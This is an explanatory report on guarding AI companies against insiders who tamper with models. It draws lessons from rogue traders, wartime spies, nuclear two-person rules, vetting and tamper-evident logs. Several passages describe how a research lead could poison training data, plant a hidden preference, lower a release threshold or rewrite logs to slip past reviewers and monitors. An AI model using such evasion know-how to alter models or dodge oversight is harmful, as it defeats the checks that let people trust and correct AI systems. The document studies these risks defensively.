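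The cash could also have exposed him. In early November 2007, his main account accounted for up to 60% of the deposits his division had to make with its Frankfurt broker. But the back office paid for all the traders together, and its procedures didn't require it to examine the breakdown. A monthly spreadsheet that would have shown the problem went only to an executive five levels above him.

Kerviel was caught after he changed the named counterparty on eight invented contracts from the subsidiary to an outside broker. On 7 January 2008 the risk department's system showed a huge exposure to that broker. He gave an explanation that the employee handling the alert later admitted not having understood, then cancelled the contracts, and the risk department closed the matter. But the contracts were still in the data that accountants were using to work out how much capital the bank needed, because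 it had been copied on 8 January, the day before he cancelled them.

When the accountants asked again, Kerviel named a different bank and forged emails to support his story. On Saturday 19 January, his superiors had someone call that bank and learned that the trade did not exist. Staff could have checked many of his earlier stories in the same way.

The bank was investigating itself, so its finding that no manager knew about the hidden positions deserves some caution. The account of the missed alerts seems more reliable because it embarrasses the bank.

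### UBS after its own review

UBS, a Swiss bank, knew what had happened at Société Générale when it reviewed its own controls in July 2008. It concluded that nobody could systematically exploit them for long, but suggested a closer look at the business dealing in exchange-traded funds, which are baskets of investments that trade like shares. Kweku Adoboli worked on that desk in London, and he too had started in trade support. According to the *Final Notice* (2012) from the FSA, Britain's financial regulator at the time, unauthorised trading and concealment on the desk went back to December 2008. In 2010 UBS decided that the closer look was unnecessary because auditors had recently covered the desk.

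Adoboli's hidden bets at UBS had lost $2.3 billion by September 2011. One way he hid them was to record trades with a counterparty called "internal". The computer system did not require him to specify which part of the bank this was, or require that part to make a matching entry. Operations staff found some of the mismatches, but they saw their job mainly as helping traders clear them up, and some hoped to become traders themselves.

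UBS had built a computer system to alert supervisors to suspicious trading. When Adoboli's desk moved to a new division in April 2011, its reports on cancelled and late fund trades kept going to his former supervisor. The reports on futures did not work until 26 August, and after that they went only to the traders on the desk.

### Why the warnings led nowhere

The three banks received warnings from auditors, exchanges, accountants and their own computer systems. The examples below come from Société Générale and the FSA, except the two Barings warnings of 1995, which come from The Independent.

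| Bank and date | Warning | Why it led nowhere |
|---|---|---|
| Barings, August 1994 | Auditors objected to Leeson's control of both offices | Managers reportedly said there was too little work to divide |
| Barings, January 1995 | The Singapore exchange asked about a $100 million shortfall in account 88888 | Leeson was away, and the exchange could not get an adequate explanation from anyone else |
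| Barings, February 1995 | A payment of $75 million didn't add up | The head of group risk control called it an "operational error" |
| Société Générale, April and May 2007 | Control staff told two managers about discrepancies that Kerviel could not explain coherently | The managers did not react |
| Société Générale, October 2007 | The desk exceeded its risk limit by €10 million | Kerviel answered the email himself, and his managers did not look into the cause |
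| Société Générale, November 2007 | Eurex, a derivatives exchange, asked about his trading | Compliance staff checked his explanation only by sending it to his manager |
| UBS, June and July 2011 | The desk broke its risk limits four times | A supervisor once congratulated it on the profit while reminding it to ask permission, and nobody investigated the causes in detail |
| UBS, August 2011 | Internal futures trades had no other side | Adoboli said he had been too busy to record them properly, and his managers reprimanded him without investigating |
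| UBS, August 2011 | Accounts showed a discrepancy of 209 million Swiss francs | A risk committee decided that no money was at risk, and Adoboli then cleared the discrepancy |

Barings's main problem was that nobody independent of Leeson ran settlement. The remedy for that missing control is to hire or appoint someone to do so. UBS had risk limits, but supervisors did not enforce them. Another limit would have achieved little, because the desk's traders had already learned that breaking one had no serious consequences.

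Société Générale had no check on cancelled trades or on trades with distant start dates, and its managers ignored several alerts. But staff also followed many controls exactly as written, and these still failed because the last step was to ask the trader, Kerviel. An AI company would make the same mistake if its procedure for a strange test result were to ask the research lead and record the answer.

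Only Barings clearly tolerated the danger because it thought it couldn't replace someone. Kerviel's reported profits ranked him 15th among the 143 traders in his division who traded with the bank's own money, so he was valuable but hardly unique. Managers are probably less willing to ask awkward questions of someone who is difficult to replace, but Kerviel's case shows that they may not ask them of an ordinary employee either.

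### Key-person clauses and insurance

Investment funds deal more formally with people they can't easily replace. Investors in a private equity fund, which buys whole companies, typically commit their money for about ten years because they trust a few particular managers. Their contract usually contains a key-person clause naming those managers. If a named manager dies, leaves or stops giving the fund enough time, the fund must pause new investments, though it can normally complete deals it has already agreed and look after the companies it owns. The investors then vote on whether to accept a replacement, and if they can't agree within a set period, often about six months, the pause may become permanent.

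A company can also buy key-person insurance, which pays out if a named employee dies or becomes too ill to work. The money can cover lost income or the search for a successor. But it doesn't normally pay out when someone resigns to join a competitor, which is how an AI company is more likely to lose a researcher.

These arrangements protect against losing someone but do little to stop that person from abusing their position. A clause triggered by departures would not have applied to Leeson until he fled Singapore, days before the collapse. Some fund contracts also have clauses triggered by serious misconduct, and companies can buy separate insurance against dishonest employees. Both work only if somebody discovers the misconduct, and an insurance payment can't repair an altered model.

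An AI company could still use the idea of an automatic pause. On the imaginary team, Ana maintains the training code. The company might decide that if she leaves, no new large training run may start until Ben has shown that he can handle failures. This gives the company a strong reason to train Ben early. But until he is ready, Ana can threaten to halt the company's most important work by resigning. The company might then be as reluctant to challenge her as Barings was to challenge Leeson.

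### Checking a model without a counterparty

The strongest checks in banking use records held by someone else. A counterparty can confirm what the bank agreed to, the cash balance must reconcile, and a clearing house bills the bank the next morning. A trained model has no counterparty, cash balance or clearing house, so no comparable record would expose a hidden preference that a research lead planted in it.

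Hiding a bad trade also takes constant work. Kerviel had to keep cancelling invented trades and entering new ones, which is one reason banks make traders take leave. But once a company has released an altered model, whoever altered it may not need to do anything more.

Reconciliation can still help with training data. Suppose a colleague approves 40,000 sample answers, and the training job's log shows that it read 40,250. Even someone who doesn't understand the answers can see that something is wrong. If the lead replaced 250 approved answers instead of adding 250, the totals would match, so the company should also compare a hash of the approved file with a hash of the file the job read. Somebody else must keep the approved file and the log, or the lead could alter both.

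A company can also check its recorded training runs against the computing time it paid for. This might reveal a large secret run, but not 250 extra training documents, which take hardly any computing time.

Dated copies of the training data and checkpoints are useful for the same reason the accountants' data was useful at Société Générale. If the company automatically saves these copies where the lead can't edit them, the lead can't hide a problem by correcting the current version. An investigator can compare the saved copies with the current version and ask someone other than the lead about any difference.

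However, matching records show only that the approved data went into the model. They will still match if the colleague who approved the data missed something harmful. The company also needs an evaluator who obtains the model directly from storage, chooses the tests and can repeat a strange result without the lead's help. UBS's experience suggests that this evaluator's promotion should not depend on the lead. Even then, evaluation is a weaker check than trade settlement, because tests can miss a hidden trigger, while another bank can say whether it made a trade.

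## How do defence programmes handle scientists who must see everything?

Unlike a bank, a weapons programme has few outsiders who can check its work. It also needs some scientists to know almost everything about a weapon, because they are designing it. Defence organisations limit what each person may see or do, and they investigate and monitor those whose access they can't limit. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War, did both and still lost its most valuable secrets to spies.

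### Oppenheimer's exception

General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project for the US Army, relied on compartmentalisation. Workers learned only what their jobs required, and nobody could travel between sites without his permission. The Nuclear Museum describes Groves as the only person who knew about the entire project. Goldberg (1995) writes in *Groves and the Scientists* that Groves saw the scientists' work as crucial but only one of many critical parts. Most people on the project built or ran plants, which they could do without knowing how a bomb worked.

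The bomb designers at Los Alamos could not be restricted to one part of the work. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, first planned to make them army officers, but gave this up when many of the scientists he needed objected. According to the Department of Energy's *Scientists and Security*, the laboratory's director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, insisted on free discussion within the laboratory and accepted that this meant tight controls on what information left it.

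By June 1943 Oppenheimer had ruled that people could read a secret document if it would help them work more effectively or keep secrets more easily. This was a looser test than whether they needed it to do their jobs. Group leaders could grant access to particular information, division leaders could recommend wider access for anyone with clearance, and the library kept a list of who could see what. Oppenheimer did not regulate conversation, though he urged people to think before they spoke.

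Oppenheimer started a weekly meeting on technical problems. Groves complained that it covered too much of the overall project, and Oppenheimer replied that it was good for morale. They agreed to admit scientists but not technicians.

Historians mostly think the openness helped. The Department of Energy credits the weekly meeting with holding the laboratory together, and notes that Groves still forbade discussion of other sites' production schedules, even though Los Alamos badly needed them. Compartmentalisation could also be dangerous. Richard Feynman, a young physicist at Los Alamos, later said that staff at the uranium plants in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, did not know that storing too much enriched uranium together could start a nuclear chain reaction. The army had kept the physics from them, and Los Alamos had to send Feynman to explain it. But nobody ran a second bomb laboratory under Groves's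 stricter rules, so we can't tell how much time Oppenheimer's exception saved.

### Would stricter compartments have stopped Fuchs?

Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in a British mission of 19 people, gave the plutonium bomb's design to the Soviet Union. He had helped design the control system for a uranium enrichment plant before working at Los Alamos on implosion, the use of explosives to squeeze the plutonium in a bomb until it detonates. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, he knew as much as anyone about the implosion bomb because he played a major part in developing it.

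Fuchs drove to Santa Fe and gave the plans to a courier, who took them to New York. The Soviet Union also learned from its spies which approaches had failed, as the Nuclear Museum's *Manhattan Project Spies* explains. Knowing this saves a lot of time, and someone close to the centre of the work is well placed to report it.

Stricter compartments would probably not have stopped Fuchs, because he worked on implosion and any compartment for that work would have had to include him. Groves also tried to keep Los Alamos from learning the engineering details of other sites, but Fuchs already knew about enrichment from his earlier job.

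They might have worked better against Theodore Hall, the youngest scientist at Los Alamos, who also spied for the Soviet Union. Hall and Fuchs did not know about each other. The Department of Energy says Hall's material supplemented and confirmed what Fuchs had provided, so keeping it from Hall would have left Soviet scientists less sure of Fuchs's information. A third spy, an army private called Oscar Seborer, had only a limited view of the project. Los Alamos National Laboratory considers Fuchs by far the most damaging of the wartime spies there. Narrow access seems to have limited what junior spies could give away, but it did little to limit a spy with a central role in the project.

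Vetting also failed with Fuchs, who had been a communist in Germany. Everyone at Los Alamos needed a security clearance, but the Americans relied on British assurances about him. Hans Bethe, his division leader, later said he had never had reason to suspect Fuchs. The army also censored letters, monitored some telephone calls and restricted travel. Its patrols confiscated about 30 documents a week that scientists had forgotten to lock away, so one more lapse that looked careless would hardly have stood out.

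Groves also set vetting aside for Oppenheimer. In July 1943 he ordered his security officers to clear Oppenheimer whatever they knew about him, because he considered him irreplaceable to the project. The officers were not yet satisfied that Oppenheimer was safe. There is no good evidence that Oppenheimer ever spied, so Groves was probably right.

As far as anyone knows, Fuchs copied the bomb's design without sabotaging it. Sabotage would have been riskier, since Bethe and others understood his calculations and could check them. Stricter compartmentalisation would have left fewer people able to check his work, just as secrecy about training data leaves fewer people able to notice a harmful change.

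### Two people at the weapon

Defence programmes limit what people can do alone as well as what they know. The US military requires at least two authorised people for almost any operation on a nuclear weapon, and each must be able to recognise an incorrect or unauthorised step by the other. By this standard, Ben could not approve Ana's changes until he understood her training code.

Sometimes a unit needs a new person before investigators have finished the background check, so it grants that person interim certification. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program* (2015) does not allow two people with interim certification to work together as a pair.

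The Department of Energy's *Nuclear Explosive and Weapon Surety Program* (2026) applies a similar idea to accidents. The order requires two independent safeguards against each credible sequence of events in which work on a weapon could cause an unintended detonation, so that the second can interrupt the sequence if the first fails. Safeguards that depend on each other count as one. Preferably, the first acts as early in the sequence as possible and the second as late as possible.

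An AI company could use this test to count its own safeguards. If the reviewer who approves the data before training and the reviewer who evaluates the finished model both rely on the research lead to explain anything strange, their two reviews count as only one safeguard.

The same order ranks removing a hazard above controlling it with equipment, and controlling it with equipment above relying on rules for staff. By that standard, a checkpoint store that nobody can overwrite is better than one that two people can overwrite together.

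Two-person control also spread to cryptographic keys, the secret settings that let a machine encode and decode messages. John Walker, a US Navy communications specialist, sold keys to the Soviet Union for years before his arrest in 1985. Afterwards the Navy required two people to handle key material, according to *NSA Implements Two-Man Control for Sysadmins* (Schneier, 2013). Schneier compares this with the NSA's later rule for system administrators.

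The two-person rule suits cryptographic keys well. In Walker's time, keys were mostly physical objects, such as printed lists and cards, and staff handled them by a fixed procedure, so a second person could easily see if something was wrong. Editing training code is less predictable. Walker also recruited his brother, his son and a friend in the Navy. They did not work as a pair, but the case shows that a spy can find accomplices, and two accomplices on the same shift would defeat the rule.

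### Who may be one of the two

The military also tries to make sure that both people are reliable. The United States created the Personnel Reliability Program in the early 1960s to screen everyone who works with nuclear weapons and keep evaluating them afterwards. The Energy Department has a similar programme for people with unescorted access to certain materials, facilities and programmes, and adopted the current version in 2004 (Department of Energy, 2004).

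The military programme classifies posts by their access to weapons and technical knowledge of them. Posts with both, such as those of missile crews and people who modify weapons, are "critical". Posts with access but no technical knowledge, such as those of crane operators and many guards, are "controlled". Cooks and clerks without access are outside the programme. Commanders must keep the number of posts in the programme to the minimum the mission requires and review it every year.

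Before someone takes a post, a certifying official interviews them and reviews their background investigation, medical evaluation and personnel file. The person also takes drug tests. Critical posts normally require Top Secret eligibility and controlled posts normally require Secret, based on an investigation completed in the past five years. Some people in nuclear command and control must also take random polygraph tests.

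Evaluation then continues as long as the person holds the post. Officials may look at medical, mental health, police, employment and credit records, including records of what the person does off duty. People must report anything about themselves or their colleagues that might affect reliability.

The certifying official can suspend a person from nuclear duties immediately if a concern arises. A suspension lasts up to three months at first, and the official can extend it to a year. Suspension doesn't start the process of permanent removal, so the official can act on a concern without first proving it. For permanent removal, the official must give written reasons within 15 working days, and a more senior official reviews the decision.

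*Human Reliability and Safety in the Handling of Nuclear Weapons* (Abrams, 1991) gives annual figures for how many people the programme removed from 1975 to 1990. In 1975 it covered 119,625 people and removed 5,128, or 4.3%. In 1990 it covered 66,510 and removed 1,900, or 2.9%. Abrams thinks the rate fell mainly because the military introduced drug testing and a "zero tolerance" policy in 1981. Over the whole period, drug abuse accounted for 30% of removals. The other categories were alcohol abuse, negligence, courts martial or other signs of contempt for the law, unreliable personal traits and poor attitude.

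Abrams concluded that at least 1,900 unstable people were in the nuclear forces at any one time. The figures don't support this, because they cover people the programme had found and removed in one year, some of them only for a poor attitude. The figures are little help in estimating how many dangerous people the programme missed.

The personnel reliability programme certified some people who proved dangerous. Between January 1989 and January 1990, three certified men connected with the Bangor submarine base in Washington State murdered other people, and a fourth, a young Marine, fatally shot himself in a guard tower. The Marine had talked about suicide and claimed to be the reincarnation of a dead soldier. His colleagues told investigators they had not reported this because he was always "joking around", according to GAO's *Nuclear Personnel Reliability Program* (1992). A Pentagon official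 told GAO that supervisors rarely learned of problems from peers' reports.

### Limited posts and forbidden combinations

A special access programme protects a secret, such as an unannounced aircraft, with tighter rules than its classification level normally requires. A Top Secret clearance is not enough for access. Someone has to show that the programme needs this particular person, and an official who controls the access list has to agree. Under US rules, the number of people with regular access should be reasonably small. Some programmes fix the number of posts, so a new person can join only when a post is free or the official creates another.

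An engineer who works on three defence programmes needs a separate approval for each. Access can still build up if nobody considers the three approvals together.

The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2013) lets experts study a nuclear weapon's weaknesses but bars them from roles in which they could exploit them. A category of information called Sigma 14 covers ways to bypass a weapon's safeguards and detonate it without authority. People with access to this information may not join a two-person team that could give them access to a weapon, and the armed services must keep track of who they are.

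AI companies have similar information. Someone who knows which malicious samples the company planted to test its data filter, or which hidden tests the evaluators will run, could design a change that avoids them. Under a rule like the one for Sigma 14, that person could not also edit the training data or the reward code. This would be hard on research leads, who often want to help design the tests. They could still suggest tests, as long as someone else chose which ones to run.

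### What an AI company could copy

Some security specialists want AI companies to adopt government-style vetting. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out that company checks typically cover only criminal records and past employment. They recommend also checking finances, foreign contacts, substance use and other possible weaknesses, and repeating the checks periodically or when someone's access changes significantly. A company could run some of these checks without seeking formal government clearances.

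The defence practices would look something like this at an AI company.

| Defence practice | Version for an AI company | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Limited posts, reviewed every year | A short list of posts that can change the reward code, the release checkpoint or other people's permissions | Someone whose code runs inside the training job but whose post is not on the list |
| Continuous vetting | Repeated checks on the people in those posts, with quick and reversible suspension | A lead with a clean record |
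| Two people at the weapon | Two qualified people for changes to the reward code and for release | Two people who collude, or a junior colleague who is afraid to object |
| Sigma 14 rule | People who know the hidden tests cannot edit the training data | A test that someone mentions over lunch |

Applying the rules to only a few dangerous steps would leave most research unaffected. A scientist could still read results from every stage and run experiments on a private copy, much as Oppenheimer's scientists could discuss almost anything inside the fence at Los Alamos. This is much less restrictive than the compartments some RAND researchers have proposed for AI companies.

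Suspending people would be harder for an AI company than for the military. If a company had 20 such posts and removed people at the military's 1990 rate of 2.9%, it would lose about one every two years. The rate could be much lower, since many of the military removals were for drugs. But the military had tens of thousands of certified people, while an AI company might have nobody else who could do the work. The company would need a trained deputy for each post before it could suspend anyone without stopping a training run.

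Vetting can also make a company more dependent on a few people. Gekker and colleagues warn that overly restrictive personnel security can create "single points of failure", slow down research and put off talented recruits. If four people understand the training code but only two pass the checks, the company depends more heavily on those two.

The checks intrude heavily on privacy. Soldiers accept unusual intrusion as part of military life, but a researcher might not want an employer to know about their debts or depression. Some might avoid treatment to keep their posts. A company could reduce this problem by having an outside body make the checks and tell it only whether the person may hold the post. Similarly, military doctors can in some cases recommend a suspension without revealing all their reasons.

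Rules about nationality would have even greater drawbacks. By 1991, the military programme admitted only US citizens and nationals. A similar rule at Los Alamos would have excluded Fuchs, but also the rest of the British mission, and it would not have stopped Hall, who was American. AI companies depend heavily on people from abroad. Two of OpenAI's co-founders, Ilya Sutskever and Wojciech Zaremba, were born in the Soviet Union and Poland. Asking about a particular foreign contact seems more sensible than excluding people by nationality.

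### Ambition at the top

Vetting is a poor way to detect a trusted leader who wants more power. Under the Department of Defense manual, certifying officials must consider dishonesty, mental illness, debts, crime, drugs, alcohol, sexual harassment, security violations and misuse of computers. A research chief who wanted a model to serve his own interests could be sober, solvent and loyal to his country. Secretly altering the model would count as misuse of computers, but officials could consider it only after someone discovered it.

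Nuclear controls have a similar gap at the top. The President alone can order the use of US nuclear weapons, but the reliability programme covers only military staff, civilian defence employees and contractors. Two-person control stops a missile officer from launching without an order, but it does not check whether an order is wise. At an AI company, the same arrangements could stop a research lead from changing a model alone, but they could not stop a chief executive from ordering two loyal employees to change it together.

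## What can logging and reviewing senior researchers' actions catch?

Vetting can't identify everyone who would misuse their access, so a company also needs to know what people do with it. Its computers can record this in a log, a dated list of who did what. A reviewer might notice a bad change in the log before release, and an investigator can use the log later to find out who made the change. Logging doesn't stop anyone from changing a model.

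### Which actions to record

Training systems log enormous numbers of routine messages about network traffic, temperatures and job progress, but the entries that matter most for integrity record changes to the model or to the checks on it.

| Change to | What the log should record | What a reviewer could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Hashes of the file before and after, its source, and who added or removed text | 250 documents that entered after the filter had run |
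| Code | The exact lines, who wrote them and who approved them | A change that one person both wrote and approved |
| Reward signals | The old and new scoring rules | A new rule that favours one company's products |
| Checkpoints | Every save, copy, overwrite and restart, with a hash of the file | A file that no recorded training job produced |
| Evaluation settings | The questions, grading program and pass mark, and which checkpoint staff tested | A pass mark that fell on the day of a failed test |
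| Permissions | Who gave which permission to whom, and for how long | A lead who gave themselves access to the checkpoint store |
| The log itself | Changes to what it records, how long it keeps entries and who can read them | Recording that stopped for an hour |

Banerjee and Aarne recommend several of these records. They want the company to keep the source address and date for web text, and the name of the model that wrote any artificial text. They also want the record of each release to state who approved the release, what tests the company ran and how the model should behave. An investigator can later compare the intended behavior with what the model does. A company worried about theft should also log who reads or copies the weights.

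### Making changes to the log visible

Suppose Ana lowers a pass mark so that a weak model can be released, and later wants to hide the change. A hash chain makes this harder because each log entry contains the hash of the entry before it. The hashes in this example are made up and much shorter than real ones.

| Entry | Text | Hash of previous entry | Hash of this entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:10 Chen tests checkpoint 12, which scores 84 | None | 3f9a |
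| 2 | 11:45 Ana lowers the pass mark from 90 to 80 | 3f9a | c71e |
| 3 | 14:30 Dina approves checkpoint 12 for release | c71e | 08bd |

The computer calculates each entry's hash from the entry's text and the previous entry's hash. If Ana replaces the text of entry 2 with something harmless, that entry's hash changes from c71e to, say, 5d42. Entry 3 still contains c71e, so anyone who recalculates the hashes can see that someone has altered the log.

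However, if Ana can edit the whole log, she can also put 5d42 into entry 3 and recalculate that entry's hash. The chain is then consistent again, but it ends in a different hash, such as 91f7. Or she could delete entry 3, and the first two entries would still match. To catch either change, someone outside Ana's control must already have a copy of the last hash, 08bd. If the system sends the latest hash to an outside auditor every hour, Ana has less than an hour to rewrite an entry unnoticed.

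Banerjee and Aarne also suggest write-once storage, which lets people add and read files but not change or delete them. This would stop Ana from removing true entries, though she could still add false ones. For training data, they recommend keeping copies in several places and regularly recalculating their hashes.

Digital signatures can show whether a checkpoint has been altered or replaced since it was saved. When the training job saves a checkpoint, a separate program hashes the file and signs the hash with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the file is the one the program signed. The secret key has to be out of Ana's reach, or she could sign a doctored file herself. A valid signature also doesn't rule out tampering before the checkpoint was saved. If Ana had poisoned the data before the job started, the program would still sign the poisoned model.

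Signatures leave a gap between checkpoints, when someone could interfere with the run. Banerjee and Aarne say a complete record would need a snapshot at every training step, which might include the weights before and after, the batch of data, the settings and the random seeds. They expect this to create major storage bottlenecks. For example, a model with a trillion weights at two bytes each takes up 2 terabytes, so saving only its weights at each of 200,000 steps would take 400 petabytes. Saving them every thousandth step would take 400 terabytes. A 32-byte hash of the data batch at every step would add 6.4 megabytes over the whole run.

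With those records and the original data, an investigator could repeat a suspicious stretch of 1,000 training steps and compare the results. But training a model twice in the same way usually gives slightly different weights, which makes tampering hard to distinguish from normal variation. Banerjee and Aarne want more research on training runs that an auditor can repeat exactly.

### Keeping the log away from the people in it

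In December 2020, Nickolas Sharp, a senior developer at a New York technology company, used his administrative access to download gigabytes of its confidential data. He changed how long the company kept its logs and renamed files so that colleagues would seem responsible, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Employee Of Technology Company Sentenced To Six Years In Prison*. He then worked on the team repairing the damage while posing as an anonymous hacker and demanding nearly $2 million from the company.

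When Sharp pleaded guilty, the U.S. Department of Justice said that he had used a commercial service to hide his internet address for most of the theft, but that a brief failure of his home connection had exposed his real address. A company shouldn't have to rely on such an accident to identify who stole from it.

An AI company should have a team outside research run the log. Training systems should be able to add entries to the log but not edit or delete them, and no research lead should be able to turn off recording or shorten the log's retention period. The people who run the log could also abuse their position, which is another reason to give an outside auditor the latest hashes. After an incident, the company should choose investigators who had no access to the affected system.

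Even a well-protected log can be incomplete because some actions are never recorded. The NSA's monitoring, for instance, did not cover all of the agency's privileged users. Numbering each system's entries helps reviewers notice when some are missing, and they can also investigate any system that suddenly stops sending entries.

### Why nearly every alert is false

Nobody can read every log entry, so companies use software to flag unusual ones. Suppose 200 people each make 100 privileged actions a day, or 7.3 million a year. If the software wrongly flags 0.5% of them, it produces 36,500 false alerts a year, or 100 a day. If one action a year is harmful and the software has a 90% chance of flagging it, about one alert in 40,000 points to a harmful action. These numbers are invented, but harmful actions are so rare that other plausible numbers give a similar result.

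Checking 100 alerts a day at ten minutes each would take about 17 hours of work, so a company could hire enough people to check them all. Keeping the reviewers attentive would be harder, because one who checked 30 alerts a day for 220 days a year would see a real one about every six years.

Google has many more events to check. *Facade* (Kantchelian, Neo and colleagues, 2024) describes the company's system for detecting insider threats and explains that even a 0.1% false-alarm rate is too high for a large company. With 10 million events a day, that rate would produce 10,000 alerts a day, and analysts would quickly start to ignore them. At 0.01%, the imaginary AI company would get only two false alerts a day, but software that flags fewer innocent actions usually flags fewer harmful ones too.

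Checking whether an action has a known reason can also reduce the number of alerts. Fabbri and LeFevre (2011), in *Explanation-Based Auditing*, tried this at the University of Michigan Health System, where the log gained over 4 million entries in one week. Hospitals often give staff wide access to patients' records because needs change quickly and a refusal could harm a patient. Fabbri and LeFevre's program looked for an explanation for each access elsewhere in the hospital's database. For example, a patient's appointment with a doctor explained why the doctor had opened her record. The program could explain over 94% of the accesses in a log of 4.5 million.

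An AI company could ask researchers to declare each change in advance, giving the file, its hash, the purpose and who will make the change. If a program matched 94% of the 36,500 false alerts to a declaration, about 2,190 would remain, or six a day. About one remaining alert in 2,400 would be real, provided nobody had declared the harmful action. The matched share could be lower than 94%, because alerts concern unusual actions and experiments are less predictable than appointments. But the company can require researchers to state their reasons, whereas Fabbri and LeFevre had to infer them.

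The explanations also have to be strict. Fabbri and LeFevre consider one explanation that the same doctor had opened the record before. This would excuse every visit by a snooper after the first. Similarly, Ana's edit to a file last week is a poor reason to ignore her edit to it today.

A research lead could also describe a harmful change as an improvement when declaring it. The program would then match the action to the declaration and remove it from the list of alerts. A company should have someone review every change of a few especially important kinds, such as changes to the reward code, whether or not the program raises an alert.

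### How insiders have come to light

In 2013 Senator Charles Grassley asked the NSA about staff who had deliberately misused its surveillance powers. The NSA Office of the Inspector General (2013) described 12 confirmed cases since the start of 2003. Many involved people looking up a partner or former partner.

| How the case came to light | Cases |
|---|---|
| The person's own admission, or a polygraph test | 5 |
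| A review of audit records | 4 |
| The agency's compliance office, by an unstated method | 1 |
| A colleague's report | 1 |
| Unstated | 1 |

When reviews of the records caught misuse, they caught it quickly, but some misuse went undetected for years. On his first day with access, one military member looked up six of a former girlfriend's email addresses, and reviewers found this four days later. A civilian who looked up his girlfriend's phone number in 2004 admitted it only in 2011, before a polygraph test. Another employee listened to women's calls for about five years, until one of the women told a colleague that she suspected it.

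The audit records revealed a third of the known cases, but nobody knows what share of all misuse they revealed, because other cases may have remained hidden. The known cases were also fairly easy to judge, since an intelligence analyst has no good reason to search for a former girlfriend's email. Changes to training data are harder to judge because a research lead may have many good reasons to make them.

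Kantchelian and colleagues provide better evidence of what monitoring misses, because they knew who the attackers were. When someone at Google opens a document, database table or internal website, their system, Facade, compares that person's team, projects and meetings with those of the people who normally use that resource. It treats a poor fit as suspicious unless several similar colleagues are doing the same thing. It then combines each person's suspicious actions over a week and ranks people for analysts to examine.

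In the test, 15 volunteers from Google's staff spent two weeks looking for sensitive information outside their normal work. Some looked for AI research, including source code and model weights. Facade found three or four of the 15 when analysts could examine ten people a day. This is a strong result in a company of over 100,000 employees, where examining ten people at random each day would probably have found none of the volunteers. But Facade missed at least 11 of them, even though the test assumed that analysts would recognise any attacker they examined.

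Facade could catch an engineer from another department who suddenly opens the reward code. It is much less useful against Ana, who opens the training code every day. Kantchelian and colleagues say Facade can't detect malicious actions that look the same as a person's everyday work, and that Google relies on other defences for these.

The known culprits at AI companies have been less careful. TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024) reports that ByteDance accuses the intern of tampering with a training project in June and July 2024 because he was unhappy with how the company allocated resources. He worked there until August, so even disruptive tampering may have gone on for weeks.

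The engineer in Beijing who deleted his company's AI data claimed it was an accident. Prosecutors showed it was deliberate partly through chat messages on his phone, which revealed that he had long used company resources for private jobs, according to the Chinese outlet 北京新闻's *程序员为干私活，恶意删除公司海量AI核心数据，被判五年十个月* (2026). A log could prove that he ran the deletion command but not why he ran it.

### Judging a change that looks ordinary

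Suppose a research lead adds 5,000 sample answers about office software to a model's training data, and the answers slightly favour one company's products. The log correctly records the file, the lead's name and the stated purpose of improving business advice. A reviewer could read 50 of the answers and find each one reasonable. To object, the reviewer would have to notice the overall slant and have some idea of how it would affect the model.

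Honest mistakes show how hard it is to keep bad changes out of training. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* mentions that Anthropic accidentally trained against the written reasoning of Claude Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. The company was unsure how much this had changed the way the final version of Mythos Preview reasons. A deliberate change that looked like such a mistake could presumably get through too.

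*Research sabotage in ML codebases* directly tests how well reviewers detect tampering. The researchers took the code for nine machine learning projects and made altered versions that led to different conclusions. They then gave auditors a paper and its code, which had a 50% chance of being altered. The best AI auditor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.77 on a measure where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect judgement scores 1. This means that, given one honest and one altered project, it would rate the altered one more suspicious about 77% of the time. Human auditors, who had AI help and about two hours, scored 0.68.

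Gemini's first guess about what to fix was right for 42% of the altered projects, compared with 38% for the human auditors. Gemini was very good at finding errors in code or mathematics, but all the auditors struggled with some changes to the design of an experiment, such as the choice of data. A research lead can most easily explain design changes like these as scientific judgement.

Honest projects also contained bugs and strange choices, which made most auditors too suspicious. Claude Opus 4.6 made the opposite mistake, often judging a project probably honest even when it had correctly identified what to fix. Nine projects is a small sample, newer models may do better, and an auditor who knows the company's code would have an advantage over one with two hours to study unfamiliar code. But half the projects in the test were altered, while almost none would be at a real company, so a much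 larger share of auditors' suspicions there would be false.

Few people can judge these changes, and many of those who can may work for the lead. On the imaginary team, only Ben can repair the reward code, so a reviewer from outside the team would need time to learn it before checking his work. A large company could ask a researcher who works on a different model and doesn't depend on the lead for promotion to review the changes. The reviewer should also run their own tests, so that they don't have to rely on the lead's explanations the way Société Générale's staff relied on Kerviel's.

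### AI systems that read logs

AI systems could read far more of the log than people can, but the high accuracy some studies report is a poor measure of performance when attacks are rare. *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (2025), a survey, gives accuracies of 93 to 96% for one system that looks for insiders. *An Ethically Grounded LLM-Based Approach to Insider Threat Synthesis and Detection* (2025) used 381 ordinary log entries and four malicious ones, so a program that never raised an alert would be right 99% of the time.

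Claude Sonnet 3.7 falsely flagged about 10% of the ordinary actions in those entries, and fewer than one in ten of its alerts were correct. GPT-4o falsely flagged 44.5%. Both models are now old, and specially trained models can do much better. *DMFI* (2025) reports detecting about 93% of insider threats with a false-alarm rate of about 1%. At that rate, the imaginary company's 7.3 million actions a year would still produce about 73,000 false alerts.

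The real figure could be higher, because *DMFI* used an artificial dataset from Carnegie Mellon University. Kantchelian and colleagues argue that the dataset's simulated staff behave more predictably than real employees, so tests on it can underestimate false alarms.

*OrgForge-IT* (Flynt, 2026) tested ten AI models on a more varied simulation, in which three insiders worked among ordinary staff for 51 days. Some models scored the same on their final verdicts even though one raised far more false alarms than another in the first round of checks. A company that compared only the final scores could choose a system that produces more alerts than its reviewers can handle.

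In one of Flynt's scenarios, an attacker phones an employee and then logs in to that employee's account. The weaker models detected the attack but attributed it to the employee. This error is especially worrying because Sharp tried to make his colleagues look guilty. A company should never discipline anyone based on an AI system's conclusion alone.

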